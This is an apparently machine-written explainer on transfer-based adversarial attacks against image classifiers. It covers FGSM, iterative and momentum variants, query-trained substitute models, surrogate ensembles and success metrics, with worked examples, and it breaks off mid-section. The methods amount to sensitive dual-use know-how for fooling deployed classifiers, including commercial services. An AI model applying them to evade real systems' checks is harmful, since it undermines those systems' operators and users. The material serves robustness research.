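# Optimisation-based and generation-based transfer attacks, and what each needs from surrogate models and training data

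## What a transfer attack is and what the attacker must have

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker takes another model that they have full access to, finds a small change to an input that makes that model fail, and submits the changed input to the target model, which often fails too. Nearly all the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The usual test dataset is ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, most often used with a thousand categories.

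The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, yet the model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16 is common on ImageNet. Papers often write it as 16/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses budgets of 16 or below because perturbations within that limit cause many errors, but people see them only as slight noise, if at all.

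In a transfer attack, the attacker has white-box access to one model, the surrogate, and black-box access to the model under attack, the victim. Many papers call these the source model and the target model. White-box access means having the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Black-box access means having none of these and being able, at best, to submit inputs and read the outputs.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its categories are similar. Kurakin and colleagues noted that an untargeted attack there may only swap one breed of sled dog for another.

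### Two objectives

Transfer attacks change a picture to raise the surrogate's loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this number is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. The attacker leaves the model's weights fixed, whereas developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss.

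Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide the field in two. In an optimisation-based attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation separately for each picture. In a generation-based attack, the attacker first trains a perturbation generator, a neural network that outputs perturbations or finished adversarial examples, and afterwards only has to run it. Write f for the surrogate, L for the loss, x for a picture, y for its correct label, and G for a generator with weights θ. The two objectives are then:

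- Optimisation-based: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.
- Generation-based: choose θ to maximise the average of L(f(G(x; θ)), y) over all pairs (x, y) in a dataset, with G(x; θ) never further than ε from x at any pixel.

Optimisation-based and generation-based attacks can use the same surrogate and loss, but they solve for different unknowns. An optimisation-based attack searches for the perturbation δ, which is a list of 150,528 numbers for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and it starts the search again for each new picture. A generation-based attack runs one long search over many pictures to find the weights θ of a generator. After that, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, and each new adversarial example takes a single forward pass through the generator.

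For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and minimises the loss instead. Some generators take fixed random noise as input rather than a picture. They output one perturbation, called a universal perturbation, that the attacker can add to any picture.

An optimisation-based attack needs no images other than the one it alters. For a generation-based attack, the attacker must also obtain a collection of images for training.

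*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks more finely, sorting more than a hundred into six classes. Gradient-based attacks change how each step is calculated from the gradient. Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on resized, shifted or mixed copies of the image. Attacks with an advanced objective function replace the ordinary loss, usually with one defined on the surrogate's internal features. Model-related attacks alter the surrogate or the way gradients pass back through it, and ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once. These five classes correspond roughly to the optimisation-based attacks of Gu and colleagues. The sixth, generation-based attacks, appears in both schemes.

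These categories don't fit every attack exactly. For example, Wang and colleagues class DiffAttack as generation-based, although it manipulates the latent space (the internal code for a picture) of a diffusion model, a general-purpose image generator, rather than training a network to produce perturbations.

### The gradient loop

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Because the budget limits each pixel separately, there is no reason to spend it on the steepest pixels only. The attacker can move every pixel by the full allowance and needs only the direction, up or down, from the gradient. Hence the signed step at the centre of most optimisation-based attacks:

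1. Start with x′ equal to the original picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at x′.
3. Add a step α to each pixel where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip: pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the range 0 to 255.
5. Go back to step 2, until T rounds are complete.

Each round computes x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y))). With one round and α equal to ε, this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With several rounds and a smaller α, it is the iterative version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues proposed as the "basic iterative method". They set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounds. At a budget of 16, that gives 20 rounds, enough for a pixel to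 reach the limit with a few rounds left to change direction. A targeted version subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for the chosen class.

I-FGSM takes many small steps because a deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so a single step of size ε follows a direction that may be wrong halfway along. Recomputing the gradient after each small step makes the attack much more effective against the surrogate, but not necessarily against the victim.

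Training a generator uses the same gradient, but to update the generator's weights. The attacker passes a batch of images through the generator, clips the results to the budget, feeds them to the surrogate and computes the loss. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the surrogate and into the generator, and updates only the generator's weights.

### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from the case of a linear model, which scores an image by adding up its weighted pixel values. If the score is w · x and each pixel may change by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is ε times the sign of each weight, and the opposite perturbation lowers it most. Either one changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n pixels with an average absolute weight of m. A change too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore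 add up to a large change in the score. On a logistic-regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range.

In an example with a three-pixel image and two models, each model answers correctly as long as its score stays above zero. The surrogate has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the victim has weights (1.5, −0.5, −1). The attacker wants the score to fall, so the signed step on the surrogate lowers the first and third pixels by ε and raises the second by ε. The surrogate's score falls by 3.5ε. The victim's score changes by −1.5ε − 0.5ε + 1.0ε, a fall of 1.0ε. An attacker with the victim's own weights would have raised the third pixel instead, and the victim's score would have fallen by 3.0ε.

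Suppose the attacker also holds a second surrogate, with weights (1, 0.5, −2). Used alone it does better, and averaging the weights of the two surrogates does better still:

| Attack built on | Weights | Change to the pixels | Fall in the victim's score | Cosine with the victim's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | (2, −1, 0.5) | (−ε, +ε, −ε) | 1.0ε | 0.70 |
| Second surrogate | (1, 0.5, −2) | (−ε, −ε, +ε) | 2.0ε | 0.76 |
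| Average of the two | (1.5, −0.25, −0.75) | (−ε, +ε, +ε) | 3.0ε | 0.99 |
| The victim itself | (1.5, −0.5, −1) | (−ε, +ε, +ε) | 3.0ε | 1.00 |

A signed step uses only the signs of the weights, so the average reaches the maximum without matching the victim's weights. Averaging corrects the surrogates' errors here because the first surrogate has the wrong sign only on pixel 3 and the second only on pixel 2, and in each case the correct weight is larger in magnitude. If both surrogates had the wrong sign on the same pixel, the average would have the wrong sign there too.

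The last column is the cosine of the angle between the weights of the model used to compute the attack and those of the victim, which measures how closely they point the same way. For deep networks, the equivalent is the angle between the two models' gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives an upper bound on the success of a transfer attack that depends on this alignment and on the size of the victim's gradients. The paper also identifies a third factor, the variance of the loss that the attacker optimises. A complicated surrogate can have a jagged loss, and the attacker may then climb a peak that no other model shares, not even one of the same type trained on different data. The example doesn't show this problem because linear models have no such peaks.

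It does show why attackers usually use the whole budget. If the first surrogate gives the picture a score of 0.7ε, a fifth of the budget brings that score to zero but lowers the victim's score by only 0.2ε. Demontis and colleagues therefore look for the most confident mistake within the budget rather than the smallest change that causes a mistake.

A fall in the score causes an error only if it is large enough to change the label. If the victim's score for the clean picture is 1.5ε, the attack from the first surrogate fails and the attack from the second succeeds. Published success rates measure only how often the label changes.

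### Four things an attacker may hold

Papers on transfer attacks often describe the attacker only as "black-box", which doesn't fully specify what the attacker has. It is clearer to say separately whether the attacker has the surrogate's weights, training images, the victim's label set, and the ability to query the victim.

Both kinds of attack need the surrogate's weights to compute gradients. The attacker can train a surrogate or download one. Downloading is now common, but it assumes that a suitable model is available. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 164 black-box attacks, points out that published high-performing models exist because other research happened to produce them, and that an attacker may find none in other domains, especially security-critical ones.

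Some images are more useful than others for training a surrogate or a generator. An attacker might have the victim's training data, other pictures from the same source, or pictures of something else. Suya and colleagues grade the attacker's data by its overlap with the victim's (none, partial or complete) and separately by whether there is enough of it to train a good model. Complete overlap covers both the victim's own training set and fresh samples from the same distribution. In a cross-domain attack, the attacker trains the generator on a different kind of image than the victim handles, such as paintings when the victim classifies photographs.

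The label set is the list of answers the victim can give. For an untargeted attack, the attacker often doesn't need it, because any wrong answer will do. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, studied targeted attacks where the surrogate has no output for the target class, so the attacker can't maximise that output. They sent the victim ordinary images from the surrogate's classes, recorded its predictions, and found a surrogate class whose images the victim tends to classify as the target class. The attacker then aims at that proxy class. This method doesn't need shared labels, but it does need a small number of queries to the victim, made once in advance.

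*Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out the usual terms of a strict transfer attack. The attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models, has no access to the victim model's parameters or gradients, and makes no queries to the victim while constructing the attack. Query-based attacks instead test a perturbation on the victim and adjust it according to the output. They often need thousands of queries per image, so rate limits can stop them. In some situations an attacker cannot query the victim at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who wants malware to pass a classifier on another person's machine and never sees the classifier's verdicts.

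The strictest case is the no-box setting, in which the attacker cannot query the victim, see its weights or obtain its training data. In the early work, as Inkawhich and colleagues describe it, the attacker still had a reference set of images from the same distribution as the victim's, and so in effect the same label set.

This list shows that an attacker can depend on the victim's training data without collecting any images, though the objectives don't make this apparent. Suppose an attacker downloads a standard ImageNet classifier, runs I-FGSM on one photograph and fools a different ImageNet classifier. Both models were trained on the same images, and the attack relies on what the downloaded model learned from them. The download therefore gives the attacker a surrogate, indirect use of the victim's training data and the victim's label set.

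An optimisation-based attack that needs "no data" may depend on the victim's training data as heavily as a generator trained on it, because the attack's surrogate may have been trained on the same data. When an attacker has only a pretrained surrogate, Suya and colleagues record the amount of data collected as zero but grade the data's quality by what the surrogate was trained on. Under this classification, the most explored setting in the literature is a pretrained surrogate whose training data overlaps completely with the victim's, with no collected data and no queries.

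Inkawhich and colleagues call the assumption of a shared training set a glaring weakness and think it has probably made estimates of transfer too optimistic. This seems right as a criticism of how attacks are evaluated. In their own experiments, though, some targeted attacks succeed between models with neither images nor classes in common, which suggests that transfer is still possible without shared data, but how much is lost has to be measured.

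### Counting successes

Two common ways to score an attack can give different numbers for the same pictures. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. For a targeted attack, the relevant share is those that the victim assigns to the chosen class. Gu and colleagues take only the adversarial examples that fool the surrogate, and define the fooling rate as the share of these that also fool the victim.

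Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures and 800 of them fool the surrogate. The victim misclassifies 400 of those 800, plus another 50 that did not fool the surrogate. The attack success rate is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The fooling rate is 400 out of 800, or 50%. The fooling rate measures only transfer, so it can be high even for an attack that seldom fools its own surrogate. The success rate is closer to what an attacker cares about. The terms are not used consistently. For example, the glossary in the survey by Gu and colleagues defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images the victim misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

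The choice of clean pictures also affects the measured success rate. Inkawhich and colleagues use only pictures that the victim classifies correctly before the attack, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.

### The 2026 test by Wang and colleagues

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison of transfer attacks under one set of conditions. They use 1,000 ImageNet-compatible pictures, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks run for 10 rounds and targeted ones for 300, with a step size of 1.6/255. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

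Each attack is then tested on eight undefended models and five defences. Four of the undefended models are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are vision transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into patches (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The defences are a model trained on adversarial examples; randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture; and three methods that try to clean the picture before classification (HGD, NRP and DiffPure). The surrogate and victims are all ImageNet classifiers with the same labels, which is the setting that Inkawhich and colleagues criticised.

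The published averages cover all thirteen victims in that list, including ResNet-50, the surrogate itself. These averages are 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures, against 49.2% for FGSM, so including it raises I-FGSM's average more. Over the other twelve victims, the averages are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM, and the gap grows from 2.6 points to 7. The effect can be larger for ensemble attacks, because all four convolutional networks serve as surrogates and are still counted in the average.

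The success rates for FGSM also show how much the choice of measure matters. FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on about 492 of the 1,000 pictures and VGG-16 on about 546. At least 54 pictures must therefore have fooled VGG-16 but not the surrogate, and a fooling rate would exclude them.

On the adversarially trained model, FGSM scores 40.0% and I-FGSM 39.7%, although the two are 18 points apart on VGG-16. This small gap suggests that much of the 40% is the model's ordinary error, which the success formula does not subtract.

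Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks directly across their six classes. The methods are not mutually exclusive, and the test combines some of them by default. Input-transformation, objective-function, model-related and ensemble attacks all run on top of MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that carries part of each step's direction into the next, so part of their scores comes from MI-FGSM.

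## 2013 to 2017: Transfer discovered, and the first substitute models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered both adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a network give a chosen wrong label l. They approximated it by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping every pixel in range, and adjusted the constant c until the network output l. This attack is optimisation-based, but it seeks the smallest perturbation that causes the error, whereas FGSM uses a perturbation of fixed size.

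A perturbation fitted so closely to one network might work only because of how that network happened to be trained. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a public set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They split the training images in half and trained three small networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had identical layers, while B had larger ones. For each network, the researchers altered the test images until it misclassified all of them, then gave the altered images to the other two networks. They repeated the test with the same perturbations enlarged.

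| Attack built on | Tested on | Same training images | Same layers | Error, smallest perturbation | Error, enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes | no | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | yes | no | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | no | yes | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | no | yes | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | no | no | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | no | no | 8.2% | 50% |

The smallest perturbations changed pixels by about 0.06 of the pixel range (root mean square) and the enlarged ones by 0.1. Random noise of the same two sizes caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.8%, hardly higher than on clean images. The smallest perturbations therefore transferred weakly between the two networks and the enlarged ones strongly, although the networks shared no training images.

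Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples still fool a network trained on different data, though much less often. Their results also suggest that the data mattered more than the architecture. Of the enlarged examples made for network A, 98% also fooled B, which had different layers but the same training images. Only 43% fooled C, which had the same layers as A but different training images and random starting weights. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three small networks and one easy dataset.

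If the owner of network A in this experiment had been an attacker, they would have held 30,000 labelled images from the same collection as the victim's, with the same ten labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) later used less data, training models on five separate parts of MNIST with 10,000 images each. With FGSM and a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, at least 49% of the examples transferred between neural networks and more than 94% between logistic-regression models, which are linear classifiers.

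### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this does not explain transfer. If each highly non-linear network had its own scattered regions of error, there would be no reason to expect two networks to misclassify the same image, let alone give it the same wrong label.

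Their alternative extends the linear derivation of FGSM to deep networks. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. If the loss is close to linear around an image, any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough step in that direction causes an error. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image along the FGSM direction and found that the network misclassified it over continuous ranges rather than at isolated points.

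To explain transfer, they hypothesised that deep networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training set. That classifier has roughly the same weights whichever subset of the images it learns from, because learning generalises. Perturbations in the same directions would therefore fool two networks trained on separate subsets.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network on MNIST to a linear classifier (softmax regression) and a shallow RBF network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near certain points. When the linear classifier and the deep network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer.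 Even that is open to doubt, since two classifiers may also agree on a wrong label because some digits look alike.

On this account, an attacker can use different images from the victim's, as long as training on them would produce similar weights. A large modern classifier could still require tens of thousands of labelled images.

### Labels from the victim in place of its data

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out to remove this requirement. Their attacker knows what kind of input the victim takes and what kind of answer it gives, and can submit inputs and read the label that comes back. The attacker has no probabilities, no knowledge of the architecture and no large labelled dataset. They called the surrogate a substitute, and they trained it as follows:

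1. Collect a small seed set of inputs typical of the task, for example ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Submit every image in the set to the victim and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

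After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate and submits the results to the victim.

Step 5 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each pixel. The attacker takes the row for the label that the victim gave to x and computes

x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x)[victim's label for x]),

where λ is a step of 0.1 of the pixel range. The formula resembles FGSM, but the attacker uses it to choose the next question for the victim. It moves the image in a direction in which the surrogate's answer is changing, where more labels help most to fix the boundary between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing the new points with random noise, and the surrogate failed to learn.

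Each round doubles the training set. An attacker who starts with 100 seed images has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. *Transferability in Machine Learning* introduced two refinements. One reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, which improves the match between surrogate and victim. The other, reservoir sampling, augments only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each round after the first few. With 400 images a round after the third, six rounds require 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

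The first victim was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and received a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and whose design they could not see. They then attacked it twice, once using 150 MNIST test images as seeds and once using 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

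With a budget of 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. The second attack is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because its seed images came from outside MNIST. If anything, the 5.5-point difference overstates how much using outside images lowered the misclassification rate, since the second attack also started with 50 fewer images.

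The two surrogates reached only 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy on the MNIST test images, but the attack still worked. On a set of German traffic signs, adversarial examples from the least accurate of three surrogates transferred at least as well as those from the other two. The surrogate's architecture had more influence than its accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.4, 75.74% of the images made with a surrogate that shared the victim's architecture fooled a locally trained victim, compared with 43.48% for a surrogate without convolutional layers. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect of architecture as limited.

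Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow repeated the attack on classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's prediction services, again on MNIST. They trained either a neural network or a logistic regression model as the surrogate, starting from 100 test images. The rates below are shares of 10,000 adversarial examples at a budget of 0.3.

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
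| 800 | neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The queries replace the labelled data that the attacker would otherwise need to train a surrogate. The victim was trained on 50,000 labelled images, and its predictions reveal part of what it learned about the decision boundaries that the attacker wants to cross. These predictions don't have to be correct, because the surrogate has to imitate the victim, including its mistakes. After the 800 queries, the researchers produced all 10,000 adversarial examples without querying the victim again.

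These success rates come from easy conditions. A budget of 0.3 is about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly five times the usual ImageNet limit. People can still read the digits at that budget because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. Both victims also misclassified about 8% of clean test images, and the success rates aren't adjusted for this. According to Amazon's documentation, its service fitted a logistic regression model, and examples had transferred most readily between models of that type in the tests on separate parts of MNIST.

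Researchers also used the attack to test defences. Defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's gradients very small near its training images, stopped FGSM when Papernot and colleagues computed it on the protected network. It didn't stop examples from a surrogate, whose gradients were intact. Training the victim on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3 limited the transfer attack's success rate at that budget to 1.31%. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers later used the attack as their black-box test of new defences.

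### ImageNet and ensembles

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined whether transfer holds on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 10 in MNIST and 43 in the traffic-sign dataset. They also objected that the researchers in earlier tests on hosted classifiers had controlled both the training set and the test set. Those researchers did supply the vict  models' training images, but they did not train the surrogates on them.

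Liu and colleagues downloaded five ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and did no training of their own. They chose 100 validation images that all five models classified correctly. For the untargeted attack, they minimised −log(1 − p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the correct label, over 100 rounds of the Adam optimiser. They controlled the size of the perturbation through the learning rate instead of adding a penalty.

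The untargeted examples made from a single surrogate fooled the other models on 61% to 95% of images. Examples made from one ResNet did not fool the other ResNets more reliably than examples made from VGG-16 did, so similar architecture did not help much. With targeted examples, each surrogate gave the chosen label to all of its own, but no other model gave that label to more than 4% of them, and larger perturbations did not improve transfer.

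An image that fools several models at once should be more likely to fool another, Liu and colleagues reasoned, so they attacked the average of four models. For a target class, the attacker minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λd,

where pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to the target, the αᵢ are equal weights that sum to 1, and d is the size of the perturbation. In each round they computed a separate update for each model and added all four to the image. They left out each of the five models in turn and used it as the victim.

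| Victim | Untargeted, best single surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble made targeted transfer possible on this scale for the first time, years before the specialised targeted methods of the 2020s. It worked best against the ResNets, perhaps partly because the ensemble included two other ResNets whenever a ResNet was the victim.

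The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 for single surrogates, 17 for untargeted ensembles and 30 for targeted ensembles on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 16 cannot exceed 16 on this measure. When Liu and colleagues kept the size below 2, the examples still fooled the surrogate used to create them but transferred poorly. The test set had only 100 images, so each percentage point represents one image.

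They then submitted 400 adversarial images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. They did not know its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they had not queried it to construct the attack. Most of the untargeted images fooled it. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with an ensemble. It returned labels close to the intended target for 2% and 18% respectively. In one case, the target for an altered picture of rose hips was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

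The researchers judged by eye whether a returned label was close enough, so the percentages are rough. The test is still stronger evidence about real attacks than the MNIST results, because someone else had built and trained the victim model. But it can't show that transfer works without shared data, since Clarifai's training images were unknown and may have overlapped with ImageNet or closely resembled it.

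### What the models have in common

The gradients of different ImageNet models were far less aligned than the linear explanation predicts. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues had found that the signs of the surrogate's and victim's gradients were strongly correlated, especially at the central pixels, where the digits lie. Liu and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of different ImageNet models and found values close to 0, meaning that the gradients were almost at right angles. A cosine near 0 doesn't rule out a useful overlap, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003.

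Their plots of one image suggested another similarity between the models. They varied the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and marked where each model stopped giving the correct label. The five boundaries lay close together. All the models failed sooner along the gradient than along the random direction, even when the researchers moved the image backwards along the gradient, which in a linear model would have made the correct label more secure. In the plane formed by these two directions, each model predicted at most 21 of the thousand labels, which helps explain why a single gradient step almost never reaches a chosen target.

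Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that the adversarial directions around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. This supports the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial regions are broad. There is later evidence against their claim that these regions arise because networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts exactly how many linear pieces a network passes through as its input changes, and reports more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

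In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the vulnerability is a property of the dataset, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recounts. Models pick up patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and any architecture that learns from the same dataset will tend to pick up the same patterns.

### One dataset for surrogate and victim

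If that explanation is even partly right, training data should be among the first things that a transfer experiment varies. The usual practice was instead to download ImageNet classifiers, as Liu and colleagues had done, which took little effort and made results easy to compare. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise tests three attacks across five standard pretrained classifiers. This became the most explored setting in the field, according to the review by Suya and colleagues, and researchers largely stopped specifying where the surrogate's training data came from when they described the attacker.

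Little in the early literature suggested that differences in training data might matter. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer between identical architectures with different training data as the easiest kind, ahead of transfer between different architectures for the same task. The MNIST figures from 2013 suggest the opposite. Experiments that deliberately mismatched the training data became common only in the 2020s. In tests of transfer among five ImageNet classifiers, every pair shares its training images, as networks A and B did in the MNIST experiment, so the results cannot show a drop like the one from A to C.

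## 2017 to 2026: Iterative attacks that overfit the surrogate less

An attack can fit the surrogate too closely to work on the victim, even when both models were trained on the same images. In the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fools its own surrogate, ResNet-50, on almost every image. One-step FGSM still has the higher average because it scores higher on every other victim, for example 54.6% against 36.5% on VGG-16.

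*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes tests on ImageNet models in which I-FGSM's success rate fell as the number of rounds increased.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) argues that FGSM underfits the surrogate, because the loss often isn't linear over the whole perturbation budget, and that I-FGSM overfits it. I-FGSM greedily follows the gradient at each point, so it can get stuck at a poor local maximum that other models may not share.

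### Overfitting to a single model

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones, so it does well on the training data and badly on the test data. In a transfer attack, the attacker fits a perturbation instead of a model, with the surrogate serving as the training data and the victim as the test data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model that works on many images and making an image that fools many models as mirror-image problems.

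An attacker with one surrogate is therefore in the position of a developer with one training example. I-FGSM fits that example almost perfectly and generalises poorly. According to *Transferability Bound Theory* (2023), most methods for improving transfer come from this analogy, and many of them have a direct counterpart in ordinary training:

| Used when training a model | Counterpart in a transfer attack |
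|---|---|
| More training examples | More surrogates |
| Momentum in the optimiser | MI-FGSM |
| Altered copies of the training images | DIM, TIM, SIM, Admix, block shuffling, OPS |
| Flat minima of the training loss | Flat maxima of the surrogate's loss (RAP, PGN, MEF) |

Guo and colleagues try to make the analogy precise. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses over all pictures. Any good classifier has a low average loss, so every good victim lies close to the surrogate. The attacker should therefore look for a picture that fools as many of the surrogate's neighbours as possible.

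This is more useful for inventing attacks than for explaining transfer. Two classifiers with the same average loss are at distance zero under this definition, even if they misclassify different pictures and their gradients are unrelated. An attacker who knows that the victim is "close" in this sense still can't tell whether a given perturbation will fool it.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, keeps a running total g of the gradients from all rounds so far and takes its step from the total:

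g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}))

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier rounds count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the usual setting, all rounds count equally. Dividing each gradient by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of its entries' absolute values, prevents rounds where the loss is steeper from counting more.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, the step α is 1.6 and μ is 1. The attack then runs as follows:

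| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in round 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Divided by its sum, 0.1 (this is g₁) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total change after round 1 | +1.6 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Gradient in round 2 | 2 | 1 | −7 |
| Divided by its sum, 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Added to g₁ (this is g₂) | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total change after round 2, MI-FGSM | +3.2 | −3.2 | 0 |
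| Total change after round 2, I-FGSM | +3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient changes sign at pixels 2 and 3 in the second round. At pixel 2 the reversal is weak, so MI-FGSM keeps moving in the old direction, while I-FGSM undoes its first step. At pixel 3 the reversal is strong, and both attacks reverse direction. Momentum filters out weak reversals, which are more likely to come from local bumps in the surrogate's loss, and it can carry the picture past a small peak.

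The division also matters because the cross-entropy gradient is tiny while the surrogate still gives the right label a probability near 1, and grows as the attack takes effect. Without the division, the totals in the example would be 2.06, 0.98 and −6.98. These have the same signs as the second gradient alone, so the momentum would have had no effect.

Like I-FGSM, MI-FGSM computes one gradient per round, but it raises the average in the 2026 test from 27.7% to 38.3%. It still fools ResNet-50 on 99.9% of pictures. According to the 2019 review, its success rate levels off as rounds are added, while I-FGSM's falls, and it won both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The variant NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to carry the picture, and averages 40.0%.

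### Gradients from the neighbourhood

Momentum averages over the points that the attack has passed through. Variance tuning averages over points around the current one. The attacker draws N random pictures x′ near the current picture x, computes the surrogate's gradient at each, and takes the difference between their mean and the gradient at x:

V(x) = mean of ∇L(x′) − ∇L(x)

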